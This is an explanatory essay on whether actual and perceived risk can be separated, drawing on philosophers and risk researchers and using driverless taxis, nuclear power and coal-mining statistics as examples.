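# Actual and perceived AI risk: whether they can be separated, and how to explain the difference to non-specialists

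## What people mean by risk, and where the contrast between actual and perceived risk comes from

In debates about technology, people often contrast actual risk with the risk that the public perceives. Actual risk is supposed to exist in the world whatever anyone believes about it. Perceived risk is a person's judgement of how risky something is, made without an explicit model or calculation. The contrast took shape in disputes over nuclear power in the 1960s and 1970s, and engineers, psychologists and philosophers have argued about it ever since. It now turns up in disputes about artificial intelligence (AI), usually when one side thinks the other is more or less frightened than the facts justify.

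Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in a city and some residents object. The company's spokesman shows the city council crash records in which driverless cars cause fewer injuries per mile than human drivers. He says the actual risk is small and the residents are reacting to a perceived risk. The residents answer that nobody asked whether they wanted to share the streets with these cars, that the records come from other cities and older software, and that one bad update could make every car in the fleet fail at once. Both sides could have all their figures right and still disagree, and they may mean different things by "risk".

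### Five meanings of one word

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), an entry by the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, lists five meanings that are in wide use across disciplines. The taxis can illustrate all of them, with invented figures:

1. An unwanted event that may or may not happen: "Being run down by a driverless taxi is a risk that cyclists now face."
2. The cause of such an event: "Driverless taxis are a risk to cyclists."
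3. The probability of the event: "The risk that a given taxi injures someone this year is 1 in 400."
4. The expected value of the event, meaning its probability multiplied by a measure of how bad it would be: "The risk from the whole fleet is 0.2 deaths a year."
5. The fact that someone decides with known odds: "The council has years of crash figures for these cars, so it is deciding under risk."

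People switch between these meanings without noticing. Hansson (2005) points out in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* that if a smoker has a 10% chance of lung cancer, "the risk" can mean the cancer, the smoking or the 10%. Professional risk analysts mostly use the word to mean expected value, and some regard this as the only correct use. In a conference talk, *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000), Hansson called attempts to impose one definition a futile "linguistic imperialism". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, linguistic evidence indicates that the technical definitions have had virtually no effect on how people use the word outside technical settings. A spokesman who quotes expected deaths at a public meeting is therefore probably not addressing what most people there mean by "risk".

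Decision theorists use "risk" differently from ordinary speakers. They say that a person decides "under risk" when the probabilities are known and "under uncertainty" when they are unknown or only partly known. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel decides under risk, while an explorer entering an unmapped jungle decides under uncertainty, since she can only guess at the chance of a snakebite and the jungle may hold dangerous species that nobody has described. Hansson accuses risk analysts of a "tuxedo syndrome", in which they treat decisions about new technologies as if the odds were known, as they are at the roulette table, when their position is closer to the explorer's. Strictly speaking, the odds are known only for idealised dice and coins, so treating any other decision as one under risk simplifies it. That may be quite reasonable for a component with a long service record and much less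 so for a new one.

### Hazard, severity, frequency and credence

A hazard is anything that could cause harm, whether or not anyone has estimated how likely the harm is. Severity is how bad the harm would be, including both how many people it would reach and what it would do to them. The National Research Council's *Understanding Hazards and Risks* (1989), a chapter in an American report on risk communication, illustrates the difference between hazard and risk with two coastlines. One has a severe hurricane every 200 years and the other an equally severe hurricane every 20 years. The hazard is the same in both places, but the first faces one-tenth of the risk. Much of the talk about "AI risk" concerns hazards in this sense, because it describes something an AI system could do without giving a probability.

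Probability is harder to define, because the word covers two things. One is frequency, the share of cases of a given kind in which an event happens. Gottschalk-Mazouz (2019), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk and Uncertainty*, gives the example of the number of weeks in which a house floods divided by the total number of weeks. Somebody has to decide what to count, and that decision can reverse a comparison. Flying, for example, may be riskier than driving per hour of travel but safer per kilometre. The taxi company made such a choice when it reported injuries per mile. If the taxis are so cheap that people travel much further than before, the same fleet could injure fewer people per mile but more people per year.

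A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. An engineer who thinks a software update is as likely as not to contain a serious fault has a credence of 0.5 that it does. Frequencies come from counting cases, but a credence belongs to a person, so two people can have different credences about the same update. Conventional risk analysis officially uses objective probabilities. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes them as frequencies or as propensities, which are supposed physical tendencies of a situation to turn out one way or another. Philosophers dispute whether a single, unrepeated event has an objective probability.

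### Expected value

Expected value combines probability and severity in one number. If 200 divers carry out an operation in which each has a 0.1% chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is 200 × 0.001 = 0.2. This is the average number of deaths per operation if the same operation were repeated many times.

Expected values are appealing largely because they can be added up. Hansson gives the example of a 1% chance of an accident that kills five people and a 2% chance of a different accident that kills one. The total is 0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.07 expected deaths. An analyst can add up the possible accidents at a nuclear plant in the same way to get a single figure for the whole plant. Even a very deadly accident can add little to the total if it is improbable enough. Hansson quotes a writer on nuclear risk who, in 1985, gave the worst meltdown normally considered a toll of 50,000 deaths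 and a probability of one in a hundred million per reactor-year. That is 0.0005 expected deaths per reactor-year, and the writer estimated that such a meltdown accounted for only about two per cent of the average health effects of reactor accidents.

An AI system that runs a regional power grid might have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a failure that kills 500 people. Another might steer delivery vans that are certain to kill one person every two years. Both have an expected toll of 0.5 deaths a year (0.001 × 500 for the grid and 1 ÷ 2 for the vans), so by this measure the two risks are equal, which looks wrong to many people. Some would give priority to the grid, because a disaster that kills 500 people at once damages a community in ways that scattered deaths do not. Others would start with the vans, because those deaths are sure to happen. Hansson makes the same point by comparing a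 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths with a 1 in 10 chance of 10 deaths. Both have an expected value of one death, but there can still be moral reasons to treat one as more serious.

A serious argument on the other side is that minimising expected deaths also minimises actual deaths when accidents are common. Suppose a region expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many accidents, chance evens out, and if the estimates are right, compulsory belts will save about 100 lives a year. The argument is weaker for rare events. If someone faces a single choice between a 0.001 probability of 50 deaths and a 0.1 probability of one death, picking the first gives the lower expected value but no assurance that fewer people will die. Hansson accepts that a regulator who applies the rule across many decisions recovers some of the averaging. He also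 sees an absolute limit, since no number of other decisions could average out a nuclear war. Human extinction caused by AI would lie beyond that limit too, because nobody would be left to benefit from better outcomes elsewhere.

The mathematics of expected value dates from the seventeenth century, but risk analysts only began calling the result "risk" with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an American assessment of nuclear power stations also known as WASH-1400. By then, people were already arguing about public perceptions of risk.

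### Nuclear power and the public

In the mid-1960s, governments and engineers promoted nuclear power as clean and safe, but much of the public turned against it. Many experts attributed this to exaggerated fears that they thought better information should correct. Public unease about new technologies in general was growing, and in the late 1960s it gave rise to a new applied science, risk analysis, which aimed to measure risks as exactly as possible.

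*Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) was an early and much-cited attempt to work out which risks the public accepts. Its author, Chauncey Starr, was an engineer who had run a nuclear company and was then dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles. He used national accident records rather than asking people what they feared, an approach economists call revealed preferences. He assumed that society had arrived by trial and error at an acceptable balance between the benefits of its technologies and the accidental deaths they cause, so the records would show which risks people were willing to bear. He reported that the public accepts "voluntary" risks, such as those of a sport, roughly 1,000 times greater than "involuntary" ones, such as those of living near a power station. He also proposed that the acceptable level of risk rises with about the third power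 of the benefit, and that people use the death rate from disease as a yardstick for other risks. Starr treated the public's state of mind as a disturbance in this analysis. He wrote of the "perturbing role of public psychological acceptance of risk", which he traced to the influence of authorities or dogma.

Starr's numbers did not hold up well when Otway and Cohen (1975) reanalyzed his data in *Revealed Preferences*. His rule that accepted risk rises with the third power of benefit rested partly on miners' wages, which seemed to climb with the danger of the work. Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 an hour as ordinary pay for the job, leaving only the part that might compensate for danger, and the relation became close to a straight line. When they fitted curves to the other activities, voluntary risks rose with the 1.8th power of benefit and involuntary risks with roughly the sixth, though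 the involuntary curve rested on only three data points. The two curves crossed, so any fixed ratio between them, such as 1,000 to 1, looked speculative. Starr's estimate of the benefit of electricity, about $1,000 per person each year, also depended on his method, and another defensible method gave about $100. Otway and Cohen did not doubt that people treat voluntary and involuntary risks differently, and they noted that Starr had hedged his results more carefully than many who cited him.

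Otway and Cohen criticized the figures but kept the contrast between actual and perceived risk. They wrote that people accept or reject risks according to how they perceive them, not according to "actual risk levels", and that accident statistics reveal the actual levels. This is a natural view of road traffic, because the deaths can be counted. But there had been too few severe nuclear reactor accidents to estimate their frequency directly, so analysts had to calculate it from the estimated probabilities of the many smaller failures that might lead to a disaster.

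Researchers on "risk perception" then built the contrast into their methods. The standard procedure, as Hansson describes it, was to ask people how serious various dangers were, call the answers "subjective risk", and compare them with expected values that analysts had calculated, which they called "objective risk". But an expected value calculated with an explicit model is an assessed risk, which is an estimate, though it may be a very good one. Calling it objective assumes that a knowable level of risk exists and that the analysts' method finds it.

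The two sides of the nuclear debate were often arguing about different things. Supporters of nuclear energy stressed how small the risks were. Opponents questioned whether to risk what Hansson calls "improbable but potentially calamitous accidents" at all, so they could accept all the supporters' probabilities and still object.

### Why "perception" is a misleading word

Gottschalk-Mazouz observes that the term "perceived risk" implies there is something to perceive, which people can get right or wrong, just as a driver can misjudge a distance that a tape measure would settle. Hansson rejects this view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writing that studies of risk perception record attitudes and expectations. Studies in the 1970s often treated subjective risk as a layperson's estimate of the objective figure, but later work found that people's answers also depend on things the figure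 leaves out, such as whether they have any control over the danger.

The residents who oppose the taxis have both an expectation about how often the cars will crash, which crash records can show to be wrong, and an attitude to being exposed, without their consent, to a danger that someone else profits from. Someone might persuade them to change that attitude, but not by showing that the cars have driven safely for enough miles, because the attitude isn't a belief about how often they crash. When the spokesman calls the residents' whole objection "perceived risk", he treats the attitude as if it were such a belief, and a mistaken one.

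By the end of the 1980s, some leading researchers had come to reject the distinction between actual and perceived risk. In *Risk* (1989), a guide to public controversies over hazards, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff wrote in a section heading that it "is misconceived". Others defend it, and Hansson (2010) describes the disagreement as perhaps the most fundamental in the field. Some researchers think physical facts determine risk, while others think risk is a social construction. Hansson considers neither view tenable.

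### Two separate questions

The spokesman's claim that the actual risk is small requires two things. There must be an actual risk, meaning a size the danger has regardless of what anyone believes, and he must know that size well enough to show it to a council of non-specialists. A person can accept the first and deny the second. For example, there may be a definite chance that next month's software update will cause a fatal crash, even though nobody can say what that chance is.

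Some AI risks meet the second condition much better than others. A taxi fleet produces more evidence with every mile it drives. At the other extreme, Gottschalk-Mazouz gives self-enhancing artificial intelligence as an example of a "meta-risk", an event that would force people to revise many of their other risk assessments in ways they cannot foresee. There is no record of past cases to support either dismissing public fear of such a system as mere perception or saying that the public is not frightened enough.

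If there is no actual risk in the required sense, the spokesman is comparing one judgement with another. His may still be much better, since it is based on millions of miles of driving and theirs perhaps on a news report. But he has to persuade the council of that by showing what his estimate is based on and where it might fail, because calling it "actual" gives them no reason to accept it.

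## The case for actual risk: people can run risks that nobody knows about

Before the taxi company's spokesman can tell the council that the actual risk is small, there has to be an actual risk. The American philosopher Paul Thompson tried to define such a thing in 1986, and Valverde (1991), in *The Cognitive Status of Risk*, quotes the three definitions he arrived at:

- Real risk is the combination of a chance and a bad outcome, as it exists in the world itself.
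- Observed risk is an evaluation of that combination made with a theoretical model of the physical world.
- Perceived risk is an estimate of real risk made without such a model.

Thompson calls actual risk "real risk" and assessed risk "observed risk", although analysts observe only the data and calculate the risk from them. He distinguishes two kinds of mistake. An analyst makes an "erroneous analysis" when the observed risk differs from the real risk. A layperson, or an expert who is guessing, makes an "erroneous judgment" when the perceived risk differs from the real risk.

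Suppose the taxis actually pose a risk of 0.3 deaths a year, the company's model estimates 0.2, and a resident guesses 5. The company's error is 0.1 and the resident's is 4.7. When the company's spokesman compares his 0.2 with the resident's 5, he gets a difference of 4.8, which is neither party's error. He would need the 0.3 to calculate either error, and he has no way of looking it up. If no such number exists, neither party is in error in Thompson's sense, however wild the guess.

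### The argument from unawareness

Thompson (1990), in *Risk Objectivism and Risk Subjectivism*, asked when risks are real. Part of the reason for believing in real risk, he wrote, is to describe situations in which people run risks that they do not know about and perhaps could not have known about. Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. People sometimes run risks of which they are unaware.
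2. If a person can be unaware of something, its existence does not depend on her being aware of it.
3. So some risks exist independently of the perceptions of the people who run them.

Ordinary English supports the claim that people can run risks without knowing it. Valverde cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who distinguishes taking a risk, which a person does knowingly, from running one, which she may do in complete ignorance. Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, gives the example of Beth, who has a heart condition that could kill her under enough stress. She never experiences that much stress, the condition never affects her, and she never learns she has it. It still seems natural to say that Beth ran a risk all her life.

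This shows only that a person can run a risk without being aware of it. The risk could still depend on what doctors, engineers or regulators think, just as Beth's reputation depends on other people's opinions even if she is unaware of it. To establish actual risk, the realist needs a case in which nobody knows about the risk.

People in a medieval village might drink from a well that contains arsenic from the surrounding rock. Nobody can test for it or has any reason to suspect the water, and when people fall ill their neighbours blame the air. A chemist who analysed the well centuries later would say that the villagers had been at risk all along, even though nobody knew. The same goes for a fault in the taxis' software that stops the cars from recognising a cyclist when the sun is low. If the fault has been in every car since the last update, it has endangered cyclists since then, including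 any who passed a taxi before an engineer found it.

Hansson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of uncertainty without risk. Someone meets a grass snake and does not know whether it is poisonous. She is uncertain, but there is no risk that it will poison her, because grass snakes have no poison. The villagers were in the opposite position, since they felt sure of their water but still ran a risk. Hansson is describing everyday usage rather than the technical vocabulary of decision theory, and he suggests that risk is related to uncertainty partly as truth is related to belief. If risk were just a state of somebody's mind, it would be hard to see how either could occur without the other.

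A sceptic may point out that the person telling the story knows about the arsenic. People often make risk judgements without mentioning their evidence. Ebert, Smith and Durbach note that someone will say "There's a high risk of food poisoning at this restaurant" and leave out "Given our evidence". In the same way, "the villagers were at risk" could be short for "given what chemists now know, the villagers were likely to fall ill". The risk would then be relative to somebody else's evidence rather than the villagers' own.

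The best reply is to argue without naming particular cases. Doctors keep discovering dangerous conditions that earlier doctors missed, so some people alive today almost certainly have one that nobody will ever detect. Nobody has any evidence about those people in particular. The sceptic could appeal to the evidence a doctor would have if she examined them, but this concedes most of the point, because whatever she would find is already there.

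### Rosa's risk as a state of the world

The American sociologist Eugene Rosa based a general theory of risk on realism. In *Metatheoretical foundations for post-normal risk*, Rosa (1998) called it "Reconstructed Realism" and hoped that it could also accommodate the best features of rival approaches, including social constructivism. He defined risk as a situation or event in which something of human value, including human life, is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. The definition does not refer to an estimate or an observer. The villagers had no doubts about their well, but their situation still fits the definition if "uncertain" describes the situation rather than their beliefs.

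The grass snake is a harder case for Rosa's definition. The walker doesn't know what will happen, so Rosa could exclude harmless snakes only by saying that nothing is at stake. But "at stake" is hard to explain here without saying "in danger" or "at risk", and dictionaries explain it in roughly those words. If we substitute "at risk", the definition becomes circular, because a risk is then a situation in which something of human value is at risk.

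In a semantic analysis of risk, danger and chance, Merkelsen objects that Rosa's main argument depends on treating "risk" and "danger" as synonyms when they are not. People can call a cliff dangerous without thinking of probabilities. Merkelsen says "risk" also involves "probabilistic agency", which means roughly that somebody is dealing with the chances. He concludes that risks are real only in a subjective sense, as things that exist for someone.

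This is debatable as a claim about English, since a person who unknowingly runs a risk isn't dealing with any chances. The objection raises a more serious problem for Rosa's argument. If his risks are simply dangers, hardly any of his opponents need to disagree with him. A constructivist can agree that the well was dangerous while denying that the danger had a size before somebody estimated it.

The best-known criticism of Rosa also concerns the size of risks. In *On risk defined as an event where the outcome is uncertain* (2009), the risk researchers Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn accepted that definitions like his give risk research a sound foundation. But they objected that if risk is a state of the world in this sense, nobody can conclude that a risk is high or low, or compare two options by their risk. Suppose a council is choosing between two versions of the taxi software. With either version,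 cyclists' lives are at stake and the outcome is uncertain, so each is a risk by Rosa's definition, and the definition doesn't help the council choose the safer one. Aven and Renn preferred to define risk by the severity of the consequences and the uncertainty about them.

Rosa (2010), in *The logical status of risk*, argued that a definition of risk contradicts itself if it mixes what exists with what people can know about it. He reaffirmed that risk is a state of the world independent of anyone who perceives it. Aven and Renn (2010), in *Response to Professor Eugene Rosa's viewpoint to our paper*, agreed that separating what exists from what people can know was attractive, but still thought it led to difficulties that their own definition avoided.

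Rosa's definition supports more comparisons than Aven and Renn allow, because some follow from facts about the hazard alone. If two wells differ only in that one contains twice as much arsenic, and the same people drink the same amount from each, the well with more arsenic is at least as dangerous, and nobody needs a probability to work that out. But most decisions involve dangers that differ in several ways at once. One version of the software may be better at spotting cyclists and worse at spotting children. To say which version is safer overall, an analyst has to know how often the cars will meet cyclists and children and how likely the software is to miss them, and Rosa's definition includes neither.

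### Risk as a disposition

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Philosophers call fragility a disposition, a property that consists in what a thing would do in certain circumstances. The arsenic in the well has a disposition to poison people who drink it, and Beth's heart has a disposition to fail under stress.

Grenier and Barton (2021), in *Une ontologie dispositionnelle du risque*, propose that a risk is a disposition whose realization is undesirable for some agent. They wanted to give medical databases a consistent way of recording risks. Under their definition, Beth's risk exists whether or not anybody knows about it, because the disposition is in her heart. But the disposition counts as a risk for her only because she would rather not have a heart attack. Similarly, a drug's tendency to cause drowsiness could be a risk for a lorry driver but the desired effect for an insomniac.

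People can run a risk without knowing about it, even if risk depends on their preferences, which are mental. The villagers had never heard of arsenic, but to be at risk from it they needed only a preference about being ill, which they already had. They could share all the chemist's relevant values and still be completely ignorant of the risk. The grass snake poses no risk of poisoning, because it has no disposition to poison anyone, whatever the walker believes or wants.

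The need to manage risks is a practical reason to treat part of a risk as a real feature of the object. Persson (2003), in *Objektiva risker?*, observes that some researchers study how individuals see risks while others study how a society manages them, and that managing a risk means trying to change it. He thinks a useful concept of risk must serve both purposes, and that the first step is to accept that the part of a risk that belongs to the object is real. Engineers who repair the taxi software change what the cars are disposed to do, which merely reassuring the public would not.

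This seems the most successful definition so far. It includes the risks that nobody knows about, excludes the snake, and shows exactly where values enter. But it doesn't by itself determine how large a risk is. Dispositions do come in degrees, since a wine glass is more fragile than a beer mug. But saying that Beth's heart has a disposition of strength 0.1 to fail this year assumes that it has a propensity, and philosophers dispute whether a single case can have one.

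### Valverde's objection and Thompson's reply

Valverde, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attacked the idea of real risk itself. He pictured a line with real risk at one end, perceived risk at the other and observed risk somewhere between them. An analyst who believes in real risk will want to move her estimate as close to the real-risk end as she can. Valverde argued that she cannot tell where on the line she is. She can compare one estimate with another, or with new data, but never with the real risk, because she has access to it only through estimates. To tell where she is, he said, she would need "nonnatural mental powers", a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher Hilary Putnam.

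He also objected that positing real risk suggests there are exact values that analysts should try to reach, and so encourages a search for certainty that cannot succeed. He allowed that real risk might be useful as an ideal that analysts strive for and perhaps never attain, but he thought it unreasonable to say that the exact values exist.

Thompson argued, on the other side, that if a risk estimate is only a report of someone's credence, it can never be wrong. Valverde answered that this assumes there are right and wrong estimates, which was the point in dispute. He proposed judging a set of beliefs by standards such as coherence, which requires a person's credences to obey the rules of probability. Coherence is a weak standard, though. Someone who is 99% sure that the grass snake is poisonous and 1% sure that it isn't is coherent, but most people would say she has got something wrong about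 the snake.

Valverde and Thompson both had trouble keeping to their positions. Valverde recommended that analysts treat every conclusion as open to revision, and added that this allows for the possibility of risks that nobody knows about. But if a risk can exist without anyone knowing about it, it isn't wholly a product of the analysis. Thompson wrote that risks are real when there is "sufficient reason to suspect" a causal sequence that would produce an unwanted event. The medieval villagers had no reason to suspect anything, so by this test, on its natural reading, the arsenic was not a real risk to them, even though real risk was supposed to cover cases like theirs.

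Valverde's amendment made the test worse by requiring that the causal sequence could produce the event "with high probability". He added that the higher the probability, "the more real and present" the risk becomes. By that standard, the risk of the worst reactor meltdown, which the writer quoted by Hansson put at one in a hundred million per reactor-year, would hardly be real. It seems better to say that an improbable risk is as real as a probable one but, other things being equal, smaller.

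Valverde had criticised Thompson as a realist, but Thompson (1992), in *Reply to Valverde*, argued that Valverde had not gone far enough in rejecting the notions of "real risk" that prevail in risk analysis, because he still tied risk judgements to a framework of probability. Thompson and Dean (1996), in *Competing Conceptions of Risk*, help to explain this objection by describing a spectrum of views, at one end of which probability has no special place among the features that make something a risk. Someone can therefore believe that people run unknown risks and still reject the engineers' idea that the real risk is a number.

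### Whether the danger has a size

Valverde's picture of the line shows that nobody can check an estimate directly against the real risk, but it doesn't show that there is no real risk. Nobody will ever know how many fish were in the North Sea on a particular morning in 1500, but there was some number of them. A real quantity also doesn't have to be exact. A mountain has a height, though it makes no sense to state it to the nearest millionth of a millimetre. So a realist can believe in actual risks and accept that some of them have only a rough size.

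The comparison with fish helps the realist only up to a point. It is clear what would make a fish count correct, even if nobody can carry it out, but less clear what would make it correct that Beth's risk of a heart attack was 0.1. Following the philosopher Richard Bradley, Stefánsson answers that an objective probability is the credence an ideal reasoner would have if she were as well informed as possible about all the relevant facts. No such reasoner needs to exist, because the facts determine what she would think. In Stefánsson's view, objective risk is therefore much like temperature, which can be dangerously high without anyone having measured it.

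Stefánsson tests this on a case from another philosopher, Rowe. Beth has aimed a gun at Adam, who is sitting on a park bench and doesn't know about it. She has connected the gun to a lottery machine containing twenty balls, and it will fire if number 13 comes out. If the machine draws one ball, someone who knows only this much will put Adam's risk at 1 in 20. Now suppose that a perfect predictor, who knows all the causes at work in the machine, foresees with certainty that number 13 will not come out. Stefánsson accepts the consequence that the objective probability is then zero and Adam faces no objective risk.

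Similarly, if it was possible to foresee that Beth would never meet with enough stress, the ideal reasoner would have put her risk at zero, and the standard example of an unknown risk would have been no risk at all. Yet her heart would have been just as disposed to fail under stress, just as the gun is still loaded and pointing at Adam whatever the predictor foresees. Knowing more about the future changes the size of the risk but not the hazard. Stefánsson can avoid putting the risk at zero if perfect prediction is impossible, but then its size depends on how much it is possible to know, and on whether the world contains chances that no amount of knowledge would remove.

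The argument from unawareness therefore shows that there are hazards nobody knows about, but not that each of them has a probability that someone could discover. A realist could try to strengthen the argument by arguing that people can know they are running a risk without knowing how large it is. To illustrate the use of "risk" to mean a probability, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a risk of about 50% that a smoking-related disease will shorten a smoker's life. Suppose that this figure already held for smokers a century ago, most of whom thought the danger was slight. Then they were wrong about its size before any statistician had counted the deaths.

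This stronger argument works because there were so many smokers. About half of them died early, which is a fact about that population whether or not anyone recorded it. Somebody has to choose the population and decide which deaths to count, but after that the answer doesn't depend on opinion. The same is largely true of a large taxi fleet on familiar roads. Beth is one person, so there is no such count for her unless someone groups her with other people. When the taxi company installs an update unlike any it has used before, an undiscovered fault may already be in every car. The realist is right that this danger exists before anyone finds it. But the spokesman told the council that the actual risk was small, and for that to be true, the danger must have a size as well as exist.

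## The case against: every estimate of risk contains judgement

Many researchers accept that the villagers' well was dangerous but deny that the danger had a size before anyone estimated it. This view is called constructivism about risk. Kunreuther, an economist, and Slovic, a psychologist, wrote in *Science, Values, and Risk* (1997) that human beings invented the concept of risk to help them cope with the dangers and uncertainties of life. "Although these dangers are real," they continued, "there is no such thing as 'real risk'". They applied this to experts' estimates too. A nuclear engineer's probability of an accident and a toxicologist's estimate of how many cancers a chemical will cause both come from theoretical models, and people have to decide how to build the models and what to put into them.

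### Where judgement enters

According to Kunreuther and Slovic, a risk assessment depends on judgement at every stage. An analyst frames the problem, decides which harms to include, estimates who is exposed and how much, and chooses a rule for how the harm increases with the dose. She then picks a unit for the result and a way to present it. In experiments, logically equivalent wordings have led people to different decisions.

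Assessing a single hazard can require many choices. *Risk, Trust and 'The Beyond' of the Environment*, by the sociologist Michael Carolan (2006), gives the example of a waste-burning power plant that people suspect of emitting dioxin, a toxic chemical that nobody can see or smell. Inspectors can test for it in the combustion chamber or in the stack, and if they choose the stack, they must decide where in it to test. If they find dioxin, they need to know what level is dangerous, which depends on whether they are considering an infant, a pregnant woman, a middle-aged man or an elderly woman who weighs ninety pounds. Someone must also decide who makes these choices.

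The taxi company had to choose between injuries per mile and injuries per year, and analysts often have many more units to choose from. In *The Risk Game*, Slovic lists nine ways to express a risk of death, including deaths per million people in the population, per facility, per ton of chemical produced and per million dollars' worth of product.

Slovic adds that each way of summarising deaths has values built into it. An analyst who measures lost life expectancy gives more weight to the death of a 20-year-old than to that of an 80-year-old. One who counts deaths gives the two equal weight, and also gives a sudden death the same weight as one that follows a long and painful illness. Treating deaths as equal may be the right policy, but it is still a value judgement. MacGillivray (2019) cites Slovic for a more general argument, that nobody can characterise a risk without at least implying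 that something people value could be harmed. A realist can accept this. Grenier and Barton, for example, count a disposition as a risk only if someone would rather it were not realised.

### Coal mining from 1950 to 1970

Kunreuther and Slovic's main illustration is a comparison they took from Wilson and Crouch. Between 1950 and 1970, coal mining became much less risky in accidental deaths per ton of coal but marginally riskier in accidental deaths per employee. They gave no figures, but both rates can be calculated from official American statistics. The numbers of deaths and miners below come from the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration's (MSHA) *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, and the tonnages from the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Coal Production, Selected Years, 1949-2011*.

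| | 1950 | 1970 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 643 | 260 | −60% |
| Miners | 483,239 | 144,480 | −70% |
| Coal produced (million short tons) | 560.4 | 612.7 | +9% |
| Deaths per million tons | 1.15 | 0.42 | −63% |
| Deaths per 1,000 miners | 1.33 | 1.80 | +35% |

Deaths per miner equal deaths per ton multiplied by tons per miner, and the average miner's output rose from about 1,160 tons in 1950 to about 4,240 in 1970. That increase more than offset the fall in deaths per ton, so the death rate among miners rose. Kunreuther and Slovic suggest that deaths per ton is the better measure from a national point of view, if the country needs a certain amount of coal, while a labour leader may care more about deaths per thousand workers.

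The choice of years matters too. In the table, the death rate among miners rises by 35%, which is more than "marginal". Averaging three years around each date gives 1.43 and 1.53 deaths per 1,000 miners, a rise of only 7%. Comparing 1951 with 1971 gives a fall, from 1.78 to 1.27. The definition of a miner can also make a difference. MSHA has included office workers in its table since 1973, which lowers the death rate without making any mine safer, because office workers rarely go near the coal.

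In *Hard facts and erratic people* (1997), the British geographer John Adams uses the Davy lamp as an older example of a case in which the measures may conflict. This safety lamp allowed miners to work where there was a lot of methane, but it also led to more explosions. Adams asks whether mining has become safer if deaths per miner and per ton go down while the total number of deaths goes up.

### The quarrel at the Royal Society

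Engineers and social scientists argued over these questions at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. According to Adams, the Society saw itself in its 1983 report, *Risk Assessment*, as helping the government to make the environment safe. It asked social scientists to contribute as well to the revised version, *Risk Analysis, Perception and Management* (1992). Adams regards that version as a failure because the contributors could not agree whether risk was "actual" or "culturally constructed".

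The journalist Julia Hinde (1997) reports in *Why talk of risk is full of hazards* that parts of the volume contradict each other. In her account, engineers, statisticians and natural scientists wrote the first four chapters and kept objective risk separate from perceived risk. The social scientists opened the fifth chapter by declaring that the separation was "no longer a mainstream position". At the launch, a psychologist asked everyone to drop the term "social construction of risk". The anthropologist Mary Douglas recalled that people shouted, clapped and hissed, and the meeting was adjourned.

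Nick Pidgeon, the first author of the fifth chapter, later described how it was reviewed in an interview with Heyman and Brown (2012), published in *Perspectives on the 'lens of risk' interview series*. His first draft followed an argument by Fischhoff and colleagues that risk assessment involves judgement at every stage, so there is no such thing as a real risk. The Royal Society told him it could not endorse this because it considered risk real. Referees also objected to a table of competing definitions because the society wanted a single one. The published volume defines risk as the probability that a particular adverse event will happen in a stated period or result from a particular challenge. This could not settle the disagreement, because a probability can be either a frequency or a degree of belief. The Royal Society still describes the volume as "not a Royal Society report" and attributes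 the views in it to its authors alone.

Pidgeon told Heyman that some risks involve more subjective judgement than others. He said past deaths are enough to work out an average pedestrian's risk of dying on Cardiff's roads in the coming year, because the city's many random driving errors add up to about the same total every year. For some other risks, he said, nobody knows enough to say what the possible outcomes are. Adams thought much of the quarrel came from treating very different risks as if they were alike. He separated dangers people can see for themselves, such as falling out of a tree, from those they can see only with the help of science, such as cholera, and from "virtual risks", which scientists disagree about or cannot explain.

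### Whether the conclusion follows

Written out in steps, the constructivist argument looks like this:

1. Every estimate of a risk depends on human judgement.
2. If every estimate of something depends on human judgement, that thing is itself a product of human judgement.
3. So every risk is a product of human judgement, and there is no real risk.

Every estimate of risk depends on judgement, but analysts use some judgements to choose a question and others to answer it. An analyst who prefers to measure deaths per ton mined rather than deaths per miner is choosing a question. Her choice may be a poor one if she works for the miners' union, but nothing that happens in a mine could show that it is false. A toxicologist who judges that a certain dose of dioxin will cause one cancer in a million people is answering a question, and she may be mistaken. If the dose actually causes a hundred, those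 hundred people will fall ill whatever anyone thinks. So the toxicologist's reliance on judgement is no evidence that her question lacks a right answer.

The second step fails for anything that people can count. As with the smokers who died early, somebody has to decide which deaths to include, but that doesn't make the deaths a product of judgement. Once the question is how many miners died in accidents per million tons of American coal in 1950, the answer is about 1.15, and anyone who thinks it was 10 is wrong. A few cases may be borderline, such as a miner injured in 1950 who died in 1951, but a rule about those only makes the question more exact. In the 2014 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk, Hansson called "objective risk" fairly unproblematic in principle, because it refers to probability interpreted as frequency.

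Facts can also show that a measure is badly suited to its purpose. The usual American figures of 0.6 deaths per billion miles by air and 24 by road seem to support the common claim that flying is safer than driving. *Risky Business* (Adams, 1999) describes an analysis of these figures by Leonard Evans of the General Motors Research Laboratory. The road figure includes pedestrians and cyclists, covers roads more dangerous than the rural interstates that compete with air travel, and is raised considerably by young men who drive drunk. Most air crashes happen on take-off or landing, so the death rate per mile is higher for short flights. Evans calculated that a sober, belted 40-year-old in a large car is slightly less likely to die on a 600-mile interstate drive than on a scheduled flight of the same length, and that on a 300-mile trip flying is about twice as dangerous as driving. He had changed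 the question, but he needed facts about roads, drivers and aircraft to show that the usual figures were misleading for this traveller.

The coal example does show that coal mining had no single risk to estimate. There was a death rate per ton, another per miner, and many other measures. The spokesman's claim that the actual risk is small is therefore incomplete until he says which measure he is using, whose injuries he is counting, and what he is comparing the risk with. Once he has specified these, the claim can still be true.

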